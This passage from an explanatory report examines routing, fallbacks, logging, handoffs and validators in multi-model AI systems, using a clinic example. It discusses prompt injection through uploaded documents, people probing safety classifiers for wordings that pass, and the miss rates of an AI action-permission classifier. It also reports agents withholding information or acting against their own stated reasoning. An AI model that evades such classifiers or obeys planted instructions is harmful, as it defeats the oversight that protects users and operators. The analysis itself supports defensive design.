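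The mistake is to apply the strong model's average error rate to requests that the scorer selected as difficult. If the strong model gets 20 percent of those wrong, it adds 60 errors instead of 24, and the total is 110, or 11 percent. Its overall error rate can still be 8 percent, because it would make 80 errors if it answered all 1,000 requests, with 60 on the escalated requests and 20 on the other 700.

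The cascade is still useful. Sending a random third of requests to the strong model and the rest to the cheap one would also cost 4 on average, but would produce errors 16 percent of the time. Compared with using the strong model for everything, the operator accepts three more errors per hundred requests to save 60 percent of the cost. The operator can't see that trade from the 7.4 percent figure. To match the strong model's 8 percent, the cascade would need an error rate of 10 percent or less on escalated requests, which the operator can check only by grading a sample of those answers. Some errors on escalated requests may even replace right answers, because the cheap model had answered half of those requests correctly.

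In a clinic, many of the difficult requests would come from patients with several illnesses or medicines, so most of the remaining errors would affect them. A cascade also would not have reliably prevented the harm in the painkiller case if its scorer, like the validator, saw only the summary.

### What newer routers add

Moslem and Kelleher found that production systems typically combine strategies, for example by using a classifier to choose the first model and a threshold to trigger escalation. Cascade routing, which Dekoninck and colleagues introduced in 2025, is more flexible. After each answer, the system can stop or call any model it hasn't yet tried, so it can skip a model that is unlikely to help.

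These systems usually depend on estimates of quality. *RLCascadeRouter* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a more accurate estimate can lead to a worse choice. Suppose that continuing is worth 0.10 and stopping is worth 0. If one estimator puts these values at −0.10 and 0, its total squared error is 0.04, and the system wrongly stops. If another puts them at 0.25 and 0.15, its error is larger, at 0.045, but the system correctly continues. A supplier's claim that its scorer predicts quality well is therefore weak evidence that the cascade performs well. The clinic should ask for the error rate and cost of the whole cascade.

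Huang and colleagues also compared existing methods on ten benchmarks with thirteen models, most of them from 2025. Using GPT-5 for everything gave an average score of 65.12 at a cost of 124.81. The HybridLLM router exactly matched GPT-5's score on every benchmark at a cost of 124.97, so it had apparently learned to send everything to GPT-5. FrugalGPT scored slightly higher, 66.36, at almost the same cost. Random routing scored 51.81 at a cost of 50.17, while one cheap model, Qwen3-235B, scored 54.70 on its own at a cost of 6.98. These results suggest comparing any router with the best single model at the same price. They don't show that routing never saves money, because operators can set routers to favour cost or quality.

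### Routing for safety at OpenAI

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its router chose a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models manually and which responses they preferred. Once users reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models handled their requests. The same question could therefore go to different models on different days even if the user had changed nothing. OpenAI soon added manual modes. The news site The Decoder reported that users could see which model had generated an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button.

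In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was moving some conversations to a model they had not selected. The Decoder reported that users had identified one such model as "gpt-5-chat-safety". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. On sensitive and emotional topics, the system could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. The router chose a model for each message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked".

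In October, OpenAI (2025) said it had been sending messages with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, but would now send those from users of GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model to GPT-5 Instant, which could respond faster. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that many paying customers were angry at losing the model they had picked.

OpenAI then made routing by difficulty less automatic. It rolled the feature back for free users in December 2025, and by March 2026 it had moved the automatic option into a "Configure" menu, according to The Decoder. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the Instant setting on the Plus and Pro plans no longer switches to a higher thinking level for a complex request, even if the user asks ChatGPT to think harder. Free users have to select "Think" themselves, and business customers have a setting that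 controls automatic thinking.

ChatGPT still switches individual subscribers between models automatically in two cases. Customers on the $200 Pro plan move to GPT-5.6 Thinking when they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. ChatGPT also "can still switch automatically for safety", but on that page OpenAI doesn't list what triggers these switches or mention notifying users.

OpenAI applied a similar safeguard to programmers' cybersecurity requests. *Cyber Safety* describes how automated monitors sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged that this would sometimes affect legitimate work. The name of the responding model appeared in the request logs for the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. Notices inside the product came after the rerouting had begun. At first they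 appeared only in a test version of one client, and OpenAI promised to add them to the others within days.

### Anthropic's fallbacks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that can stop a request and hand it to a less capable model. Anthropic initially hid one of these safeguards. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for altering some answers without notice. The article described the safeguard's target as distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, but Anthropic's own statement, reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, refers to work on developing frontier language models. Anthropic promised that flagged requests would from then on visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did.

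The current rules depend on the model and the subject. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier model development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
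| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

"Dual-use" covers subjects with both beneficial and harmful applications, such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. Opus 5 and 5.5 also block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and no second model answers instead.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and data from connected services, so a document can trigger the switch even when the user's message is harmless. A clinic might trigger it by attaching a toxicology report to a question, although Anthropic says Opus 5.5 remains available for everyday health questions and for interpreting lab results.

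In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the less capable model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the flagged text is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to another model.

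None of this happens by default for companies that use Claude through the API. Their software receives a refusal unless the developer has configured a fallback, and the patient sees a notice only if the clinic's assistant displays one. A developer can name up to three fallback models or accept Anthropic's default, which may differ by subject and change over time. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* recommends that developers name the models if they want to control which ones serve refused requests. Naming them seems safer for a clinic, because the default could be a model that nobody has tested on the clinic's questions.

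### How a record can name the wrong model

The simplest mistake is to log the model that the software requested, because the log will be wrong whenever a fallback answers. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn of this in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide that Anthropic published in June, and also explain why it is not enough to look for the marker that the API inserts at a switch.

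After a fallback, the API remembers for about an hour which model took over, and sends later messages in that conversation straight to it. This "sticky routing" avoids paying for a request that the first model would probably decline again. A message that goes straight to the fallback model carries no marker, because no model declined it. Suppose the clinic's medication specialist runs on Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 as its fallback, and a patient sends three messages:

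| Message | Model that answered | Fallback marker | Attempts in the usage record |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to take an antibiotic | Opus 5.5 | No | Opus 5.5 answered |
| How a pesticide damages nerve cells | Opus 5 | Yes | Opus 5.5 declined, Opus 5 answered |
| Whether to take the usual dose of the painkiller | Opus 5 | No | Opus 5 answered as a fallback |

The response's model field lists Opus 5, though anyone who counted markers would attribute the painkiller advice to Opus 5.5. The field alone can't show whether the software asked for Opus 5 or got it as a substitute. The usage record, which lists each attempt for billing, does show this, and Bricken and colleagues recommend checking it on every turn.

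Sometimes two models write parts of the same answer. If a classifier stops a model after part of its reply has appeared on the user's screen, the fallback model continues from the partial text. The first event in the data stream contains the name of the model that declined, so Anthropic tells developers to take the second model's name from the marker and the final usage record. Details like these change. According to the June guide, a streamed reply had no marker if a classifier stopped it before any text appeared, but in the current documentation the marker comes first.

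Bricken and colleagues note that when one agent in a multi-model system receives a refusal, only that agent moves to the fallback model. The clinic's summariser and medication specialist could therefore start on the same model and finish on different ones. Developers can also forget to configure the fallback for retry buttons and other features that build their own requests, so two attempts at the same question follow different rules.

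If a system doesn't record which model served each call, a switch between models can go unnoticed. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) asked several language models to judge whether proposed agent actions were safe, in order to test whether different automated safety checks miss the same cases. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of these judges and recorded the model that served each call. The record showed that Claude Opus 4.8 had completed 50 of the 112 batches. Twelve of those batches followed a refusal, and two showed some other trace of a version change. The switch in the remaining 36 was visible only in the record of which model served the call.

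The switches were also unevenly distributed across the sets of cases. Of the actions that a check should have blocked, Opus 4.8 judged 79 percent in one set and 32 percent in another, so a difference between the two sets could have come from the model instead of the cases. Yang had planned to base the main analysis on the version that served the most batches, but that would have left only 279 of the 560 actions. He instead reported all batches and split the results by version as a further test.

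Yang draws no conclusion about the cause. Sticky routing would produce switches without a marker, and a cybersecurity classifier might flag cases about stolen credentials or network attacks. But this explanation is a guess, because Yang ran the tests through a coding assistant that could have had its own routing.

The study also shows why the exact version matters. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Yang requested another judge as "deepseek-chat", an alias that the supplier can point at a new version at any time, and "deepseek-v4-flash" answered all 1,638 calls. Results can still vary when the recorded version is the same. An Opus judge missed 72 dangerous actions in one collection and 48 in another, under different collection conditions.

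### What a routing record needs

A routing record should let an investigator establish which model answered and why the system chose it. For each call by each component, it should contain:

- the time, with identifiers for the conversation and the component, because components can switch separately
- the model name exactly as the software sent it, and the exact version that the supplier reported for every attempt
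- the reason for the choice, such as a router's estimate, a low score in a cascade, a refusal and its category, a usage limit or an earlier fallback
- the version of the routing rules, with any score and threshold, since a later change to the threshold would make an old decision impossible to reproduce
- the instructions and settings, or a fingerprint of them that reveals any change
- which model wrote which part of the answer, and any answer that the system discarded
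- whether the user received a notice.

In a cascade, the discarded answers are worth keeping because they show whether escalation led to a better answer. They may contain health data, so the clinic should restrict access to them and set a date to delete them.

The clinic has to rely on the supplier to report which model answered. If the supplier changed a model without changing its name, the served-model field would not show it. Running a fixed set of test questions at regular intervals could reveal a large change in behaviour, but not its cause. A log can show that a switch happened, but it may not explain why the supplier chose that replacement, because the supplier may keep its reasons private. Anthropic, for example, does not publish each model's default routing in its list of models.

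### Whether to tell users about each switch

The best argument for telling users which model answered is that they may act differently if they know. A security engineer whose legitimate request was flagged can reword it, apply for an access programme or use another tool, but only if they know that a weaker model answered. According to WinBuzzer, researchers objected to Anthropic's hidden safeguard because an evaluation gives misleading results if the model's answers get worse without notice. Yang's experience supports their objection, because without the served-model field he would have credited Opus 5 with an older model's judgements. Users may also find out without being told, as they did when they identified OpenAI's safety router.

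Visible safeguards are easier to probe, however, because someone looking for a way around a classifier can try different wordings and see which ones pass. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, Anthropic now charges for refusals in biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract reasoning, even when they arrive before any output. It does not charge for early refusals in cybersecurity. The charged categories are those in which it measures few false positives, so relatively few honest users should pay for a mistaken refusal. Charging makes probing more expensive without hiding the switch, though it would hardly deter a well-funded attacker.

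Notices can also be a nuisance. In the cascade above, 30 percent of answers would carry one, and most patients would have no use for the model's name. During a conversation about distress, a notice of a switch to a safer model might feel like a rebuke. Turley's compromise of naming the model when asked avoids the interruption but helps only people who already suspect a switch.

When a question is escalated to a stronger model, the switch should be recorded, but the patient doesn't need to be told. Patients should be told when a safety fallback leaves them with a less capable model, because they can respond to that. The clinic should be able to see every switch, including those its patients never hear about. A notice to a patient should explain the practical effect, such as "The assistant can't answer this fully, so a nurse will reply", which is more useful than the name of a model.

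## Deciding how far one model should rely on another's message

A routing record can show which model wrote the clinic's summary, but the medication specialist still has to decide how far to rely on it. A message from another model can contain information, such as "The patient is otherwise healthy," and instructions, such as "Recommend the usual dose." The specialist needs to check separately whether the information is true and whether the sender has the authority to give the instruction, because a sender's authority does not determine whether its information is correct.

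The problem in the painkiller case was the information. No component gave the medication specialist an improper order, so even a perfect rule about authority would not have blocked the summary.

### Who may give a model instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its system messages, then instructions from the developer, then those from the user, and last a set of defaults that context can override. Tool messages, the model's own messages, quoted text and attached files have no authority. The model should treat any instruction in them as information, unless somebody higher in the ranking has delegated authority to it. A subordinate model's report would usually reach the lead model as a tool message, so the lead model would have no duty to obey if the report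 ended with "now email the patient".

People can delegate authority without saying so. A programmer who asks a coding assistant for a new feature presumably wants it to follow the project's own instruction file. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version clarified that a model may give relevant tool outputs this implicit authority when that fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The rules are stricter when a model delegates work to subagents. It needs explicit authorisation to create them, must keep them within the limits it agreed with the user, and must respect any later request to stop.

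The application, not the model, sets each message's role, so the ranking works only if the application labels messages correctly. If the clinic's orchestrator pastes the summary into the patient's message as plain text, any instruction in the summary has the patient's authority, even if a stranger planted it in a letter that the patient uploaded. If the orchestrator instead puts the summary in a marked block of untrusted text, or in a data format such as JSON, the same instruction has no authority. OpenAI strongly advises developers to do this, but acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

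Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which names three kinds of "principal" whose wishes the model should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build on its API, and the end users. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, sums up the rule for everything else by saying that the model should follow instructions only from principals and trust information only if it trusts the source. An orchestrator that writes a subagent's instructions would naturally act as its operator or user, and would then treat the subagent's report as information rather than instructions.

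The two companies largely agree about orders from other models but differ more in method. OpenAI attaches a fixed ranking to message roles and leaves unclear cases to judgement, while Anthropic prefers that the model weigh many considerations together. A ranking is easier to test, since a builder can put a forbidden instruction in a tool message and see whether the model obeys. Judgement may work better in arrangements nobody foresaw, but its results are harder to predict. The clinic's models come from two suppliers, which may have trained them on different rules, so the company assembling the system should use ordinary code to enforce the most important limits.

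OpenAI revised its document in August 2026 and, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, again in October 2026, with new guidance on oversight, memory and other subjects, so a builder should check the version in force.

### How a model comes to be misled

A message can mislead even if every word in it is true, as a summary that left out the kidney line would. Context can also disappear within one conversation. ChatGPT cuts parts of conversations that grow too long, and OpenAI notes that users may not know which parts the model can still see.

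Uncertainty is also easy to lose through small changes as models pass a claim along. Suppose one model reads a record without a recent kidney test and writes "kidney function probably normal". A second model shortens this to "kidney function normal", and a third treats it as a test result. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case from an experiment in which agents estimated probabilities. Later agents in a chain committed to a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents criticised one another's estimates, and a correct minority view disappeared.

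Rules about whose instructions a model should follow help against prompt injection, because the planted text is an instruction. They don't help when the planted text is a false statement such as "kidney tests normal", so the receiving model also needs some way to check where a statement came from.

The usual reference for how often such faults occur is MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025). An early version drew on 150 tasks in five software frameworks, and *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that expert human annotators identified the failures. The later version covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in verifying the result. *ToMAS* (2026) describes misalignment between agents as a failure to correctly track, interpret or respond to one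 another's roles, knowledge or intentions. A language model labelled the larger set of traces, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), so any shares calculated from it depend partly on how that model classified the failures.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same taxonomy and puts misalignment between agents at 32.3 percent, a figure it presents as a result for its own agents' runs. It would be easy to read this as a third of failures coming from bad communication, but the breakdown doesn't support that:

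| Failure mode | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| An agent's actions contradict its own stated reasoning | 13.2 |
| An agent drifts from its task | 7.4 |
| An agent proceeds without asking for clarification | 6.8 |
| An agent restarts the conversation | 2.2 |
| An agent ignores another's input | 1.9 |
| An agent withholds information | 0.8 |

A model working alone can contradict its own reasoning or drift from its task. The only failures that clearly concern what passes between agents are failures to ask, to listen and to share, which add up to 9.5 percent. The clinic summariser's omission would count as withheld information, which *LumiMAS* (2025) defines as a failure to share critical data across agents. The 0.8 percent for that mode may be too low, because anyone who labels a run without the source record would miss such an omission.

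*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) built a newer taxonomy of these failures from runs that ended in a wrong answer. Such a sample can show which faults accompany failure, but not how often the same faults occur in runs that end in a correct answer.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues, who argue that better base models will not be enough to remove all of these failures. That seems right for the clinic, where a more capable medication specialist would still lack the diagnosis. But it might ask about kidney disease before recommending the drug, so better models could still help.

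### When models agree with one another

When several models give the same answer, their agreement is weaker support for it if some of them changed their answers after seeing the others' than if they all answered independently. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured the effect of seeing other models' answers, controlling for changes that would have happened anyway.

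Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. Each copy then answered 1,040 questions on which the copies had disagreed again under three conditions: without seeing any other answer, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

When the copies reconsidered alone, they changed 37 percent of their answers. Without this control, many of those changes would have looked like the result of peer pressure. Of the answers the copies had kept in the control, they switched 29.3 percent to a peer's answer when they saw the other answers without reasons. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

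Whether following the group helps depends on how many of its members are correct. Hao and colleagues built groups of four peers and set how many gave the correct answer. Accuracy was 5.6 percent when no peer was correct, 14.0 percent with one, 61.2 percent with two and 89.2 percent with three. One correct peer was therefore usually not enough to produce a correct answer, which fits the case in which the minority view disappeared.

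On the disputed questions, individual copies were right 45.9 percent of the time when they shared their full reasoning, compared with 42.2 percent when they reconsidered alone. But a majority vote across all 4,900 questions was right 77.35 percent of the time in both conditions, because sharing the reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong. Sharing the reasoning also used 57 percent more tokens.

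A second experiment tested what makes a wrong answer persuasive. One peer gave the wrong answer in four forms, and the table shows how often each model adopted it.

| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| General text that solved nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
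| Plausible but wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The rates are too high to apply elsewhere, because Hao and colleagues selected cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. The differences between rows are more informative. A confident claim barely changed GPT-4o's adoption rate but raised Qwen3-Plus's by 14.4 points. Plausible wrong reasoning persuaded all three models more often than general text did, but the texts also differed in length, so the quality of the reasoning may not explain the whole effect.

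Hao and colleagues told models to be more independent in the fifth of cases where a switch of answer seemed most likely. Harmful switches became rarer, but so did helpful ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve. Their predictor could identify which answers were likely to change but was much worse at identifying harmful changes. Without some way to check whether an answer is right, making a model less likely to switch also makes it more likely to reject helpful corrections.

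These experiments used identical or constructed peers, one round of exchange and questions with known answers, so the percentages may not carry over to a clinic, but the result about what the group knows probably does. If the clinic added a second medication model and gave it the same summary, the two models would probably agree, but their agreement would give no information about the patient's kidneys.

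### Barrak's planner, executor and critic

In a chain, a later model can correct an earlier model's work or make it worse. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured both effects. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the task after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed both answers and gave the final one.

Barrak counted a repair when the executor turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a harm when it did the reverse. He scored the critic the same way against the executor's answer. Calculating these rates requires knowing the right answers, so an operator can't do it on live questions without a grader.

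The three models were GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now superseded. Barrak gives the Claude version as 3.5 Sonnet when he describes how he selected the models, but as Sonnet 4 in his results. He tested eight combinations on 263 multiple-choice questions from AGIEval (standardised exams), 127 from PythonIO (programming) and 283 from LogiQA (logic). He ran each combination once as a simple pipeline and once with what he calls an accountable protocol, a structured handoff that passed answers in a consistent format and recorded every stage.

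| Planner, executor, critic | AGIEval, simple → structured (%) | PythonIO, simple → structured (%) | LogiQA, simple → structured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 57.4 → 77.2 | 73.2 → 89.0 | 71.5 → 71.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 81.4 → 90.9 | 99.2 → 99.2 | 79.6 → 80.6 |
| Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | 89.0 → 86.7 | 63.8 → 96.9 | 78.5 → 79.9 |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | 89.0 → 89.7 | 61.4 → 97.6 | 79.6 → 79.5 |
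| Claude, Gemini, Gemini | 91.3 → 90.5 | 99.2 → 98.4 | 82.8 → 83.4 |
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 87.1 → 92.4 | 71.7 → 99.2 | 81.3 → 83.8 |
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 91.3 → 92.4 | 71.7 → 98.4 | 78.5 → 82.3 |
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 91.6 → 93.5 | 99.2 → 99.2 | 81.3 → 85.2 |

Some of the pipelines' gains are large, but Gemini alone did about as well as the best pipelines, scoring 92.4 percent on AGIEval, 99.2 percent on PythonIO and 84.5 percent on LogiQA. The best pipeline on AGIEval beat it by three questions out of 263, and the best pipelines on PythonIO tied with it. On LogiQA the triple-Gemini pipeline won by two questions, although Barrak's text lists 85.5 percent for the pipeline of Gemini, Gemini and GPT-4o, which would make that one the winner. Barrak estimates that the structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model and took much longer to answer.

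The comparison measures more than the effect of the handoff. A planner answers before any handoff, so if nothing else differed, it should score about as well as the same model alone. On PythonIO, however, Claude was right 53.5 percent of the time alone and 96.1 percent as a planner, and GPT-4o rose from 69.3 to 89.0 percent. Something else must have changed, perhaps the instructions or the way the program read the answers. For the all-Claude pipeline, nearly all of the 36-point gain on PythonIO was already present in the first answer.

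The AGIEval result for three copies of GPT-4o is better evidence that the handoff helped. GPT-4o was correct about 59.5 percent of the time as the planner, so most of the rise to 77.2 percent came from the later stages. But the same unexplained change could also have helped those stages. To isolate the handoff's effect, an experimenter would change only the format of the message, keep the instructions, information and scoring the same, and repeat each run several times.

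The repair and harm rates, combined across the three benchmarks, were:

| Model and role | Repair rate (%) | Harm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, executor | 1.27 | 0.25 |
| Gemini, critic | 2.66 | 0.25 |
| Claude, executor | 10.01 | 0.25 |
| Claude, critic | 3.04 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o, executor | 2.28 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o, critic | 5.20 | 0.89 |

Barrak concludes that Gemini should plan, Claude execute and GPT-4o criticise. But the repair rates seem to be shares of all cases, because if they were shares of wrong answers only, there would be too few repairs to explain the pipelines' gains. If so, a model that receives few errors can't have a high repair rate, however good it is at repairing. Claude may have had more errors to repair as an executor, because it sometimes followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner, while Gemini followed only Claude or itself. Three copies of Gemini did at least as well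 as Barrak's recommended line-up on every benchmark, though at a higher cost.

Dividing repairs by the number of wrong answers received, and harms by the number of right ones, is more useful. Suppose a critic, a model that reviews and can rewrite another model's answers, repairs 25 percent of wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of right ones. If 200 of 1,000 incoming answers are wrong, it repairs 50 and spoils 40, a net gain of 10. If a better planner sends only 40 wrong answers out of 1,000, the same critic repairs 10 and spoils 48, a net loss of 38. A clinic that upgrades its medication-specialist model should therefore measure again whether its critic still helps.

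### A handoff format for the clinic's summary

A better handoff would let the receiving model see what each statement rests on. Suppose the patient's record lists three diagnoses: high blood pressure, migraine and kidney disease. The summariser sends this message:

> High blood pressure and migraine. One blood pressure tablet a day. No drug allergies. Otherwise healthy.

"Otherwise healthy" is a guess worded as a finding, and the third diagnosis is missing. The format below has five fields, and ordinary code fills some of them.

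| Field | What the message now contains | Filled by |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | High blood pressure; migraine; one blood pressure tablet a day; no drug allergies; otherwise healthy | Summariser |
| Evidence | The matching lines of the record, copied exactly; none for "otherwise healthy" | Code, from line numbers that the summariser supplies |
| Source | Diagnosis list, lines 1 and 2; medicines list, line 1; allergy list, line 1; date of the record | Code |
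| Confidence | First four claims "stated in the record"; "otherwise healthy" marked "inferred" | Summariser, with code rejecting "stated" if no line matches |
| Left out | One of three diagnoses, line 3 of the list | Code |

The last field matters most for this patient. A summariser that left the kidney diagnosis out of its message could also leave it out of this field, so it is safer to have code fill the field in by comparing the list of diagnoses with the message. If any diagnosis is missing, the orchestrator can then fetch it or send the question to a nurse before anyone recommends a dose. For a list this short, it would be simpler still to copy all the diagnoses and have the summariser condense only the long notes.

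The confidence field records how the sender arrived at a claim, because a phrase such as "90 percent sure" may only express a confident tone as a number. The evidence field should contain lines from the record and no argument, because Hao and colleagues found that plausible reasoning makes wrong answers more persuasive. The receiver should also treat the whole message as data without authority, so that it reads an instruction planted in a copied line as part of the record and does not follow it.

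Some failures would still get through. If the kidney disease appears only in a scanned letter, the code counts two diagnoses and reports nothing missing. The format can't correct an outdated record, and it would accurately copy the wrong patient's record. A line may also be in the record but not support the claim beside it, which a matching program would not detect. And the medication specialist may ignore the warning. *ToMAS* reports that agents often fail to combine distributed information even when they exchange messages successfully.

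A completed form can also look more trustworthy than it is. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* warns that superficial monitoring can make an unreliable system appear sound. The clinic can test the format by removing important lines from fictional patients' summaries and counting how often the specialist or the orchestrator reacts.

### Messages that are not text

Models can also exchange internal representations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. Researchers have connected models this way so that the receiver can use the sender's calculations directly. This can save the time needed to write and read a message, and it may preserve distinctions that a short text would lose. Two different models usually need a trained converter between them because the same numbers mean different things in each.

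The clinic would mainly lose the ability to inspect the summary. A nurse could not read it, a filter could not search it for an insurance number, and code could not compare its lines with the record. An engineer could replay the step if the numbers were stored in the log, but nobody could tell from them whether the kidney diagnosis was present. Another model could translate the numbers into text, but someone would have to check that the translation was complete. Labels like those in FIDES would still work, because they depend on where data came from, not what it looks like.

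The clinic is unlikely to face this soon, because its models come from two different suppliers, and companies that sell access to a model generally don't let customers read or replace its internal state. A company that runs its own models could pass internal state between them. If it did this in a medical product, it would need to include a readable copy of the facts alongside the numbers, and to test whether the receiving model's answer changes when a fact in that copy changes at the source.

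## Choosing a validator and deciding what it sees

The clinic's validator approved the painkiller because it relied on the same incomplete summary as the medication specialist. A validator is most useful when it has evidence that the model it checks lacked, and the common kinds of validator differ widely in how much of this evidence they have.

### Six kinds of validator

| Kind | Evidence that the checked model lacked | What it leaves unchecked |
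|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Limits or lists that someone wrote in advance | Cases the author did not foresee |
| Trained classifier | Many labelled examples of good and bad outputs | Cases unlike the examples |
| Language-model judge | Often none, unless the builder supplies a source or a reference answer | Mistakes the judge would make itself |
| Running tests | What happens when a computer executes the output | Behaviour that no test covers |
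| Formal proof checker | Mechanical confirmation that each step follows from the premises | Whether the premises are true and the right statement was proved |
| Human review | Knowledge from outside the system, such as a call to the patient | Whatever the reviewer has no time to read |

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey these kinds of checks in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. They point out that running a program gives firm evidence about that program, but if the model misread the task, the computer will execute the wrong program. Proof checkers have the same limitation. Someone working from the clinic's summary could correctly prove that the usual dose is safe for a patient with no kidney disease.

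A language-model judge is the most flexible of the six validators because it can read any answer on any subject, but it often adds only a second reading of the same text. For the painkiller, the simplest validator would have been the best. A few lines of code could look the drug up in a table of drugs to avoid in kidney disease and check the diagnosis list in the record for that condition. The code would miss any drug not in the table, so the clinic would still want a judge or a nurse for other cases.

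### What one accuracy figure hides

Suppose a validator rejects 80 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of correct ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 ordinary questions, of which the specialist gets 50 wrong, and 1,000 hard questions, of which it gets 600 wrong.

| | Ordinary questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers stopped | 40 | 480 |
| Good answers stopped | 95 | 40 |
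| Wrong answers passed | 10 | 120 |
| Good answers passed | 855 | 360 |
| Share of passed answers that are wrong | 10 of 865 (1.2%) | 120 of 480 (25%) |

The validator's miss rate and false alarm rate are the same in both columns, yet an answer it approves is much more likely to be wrong on the hard questions. A flagged answer is also more likely to be wrong there: 480 of 520 flagged answers are wrong on hard questions, compared with only 40 of 135 on ordinary ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how far either an approval or a flag can be trusted. The validator decides correctly 89.5 percent of the time on ordinary questions, but a validator that approved everything would score 95 percent and catch no errors.

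The two rates also change with the questions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. The checkers rejected right answers more often when the problem was hard. If the false alarm rate on the clinic's hard questions rose from 10 to 30 percent, only 280 good answers would pass, and 30 percent of the approved answers would be wrong.

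The share of wrong answers that the checkers caught had no consistent relation to difficulty, but it fell substantially when a stronger model had written the answers. A clinic that upgrades its medication specialist may therefore get fewer errors, but its validator may catch a smaller share of them. A stronger validator did not always help, and GPT-4o sometimes did no better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Newer models would have different rates, so the direction of these effects is more useful than their size.

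Tests of one commercial validator show how much the rates can vary. The validator is a classifier used in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, where it approves or blocks the assistant's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results on real and synthetic actions, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds a later test on dangerous commands. An outside study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used requests that made the user's aim clear but not the permitted scope. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that study's figures.

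| Test set | Miss rate (%) | False alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions: 52 dangerous, 10,000 ordinary | 17 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7 | Not reported |
| 1,053 trials with dangerous commands | 11 | Not reported |
| 253 actions after ambiguous requests | 81.0 | 19.8 |

The 81 percent comes partly from file edits inside the user's project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. Among the actions that should have reached the classifier, the miss rate was still 70.3 percent. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so this figure is weak evidence of the miss rate in ordinary use. A buyer should ask for both rates on cases like their own and ask which actions the validator never receives.

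### When the validator has only what misled the model

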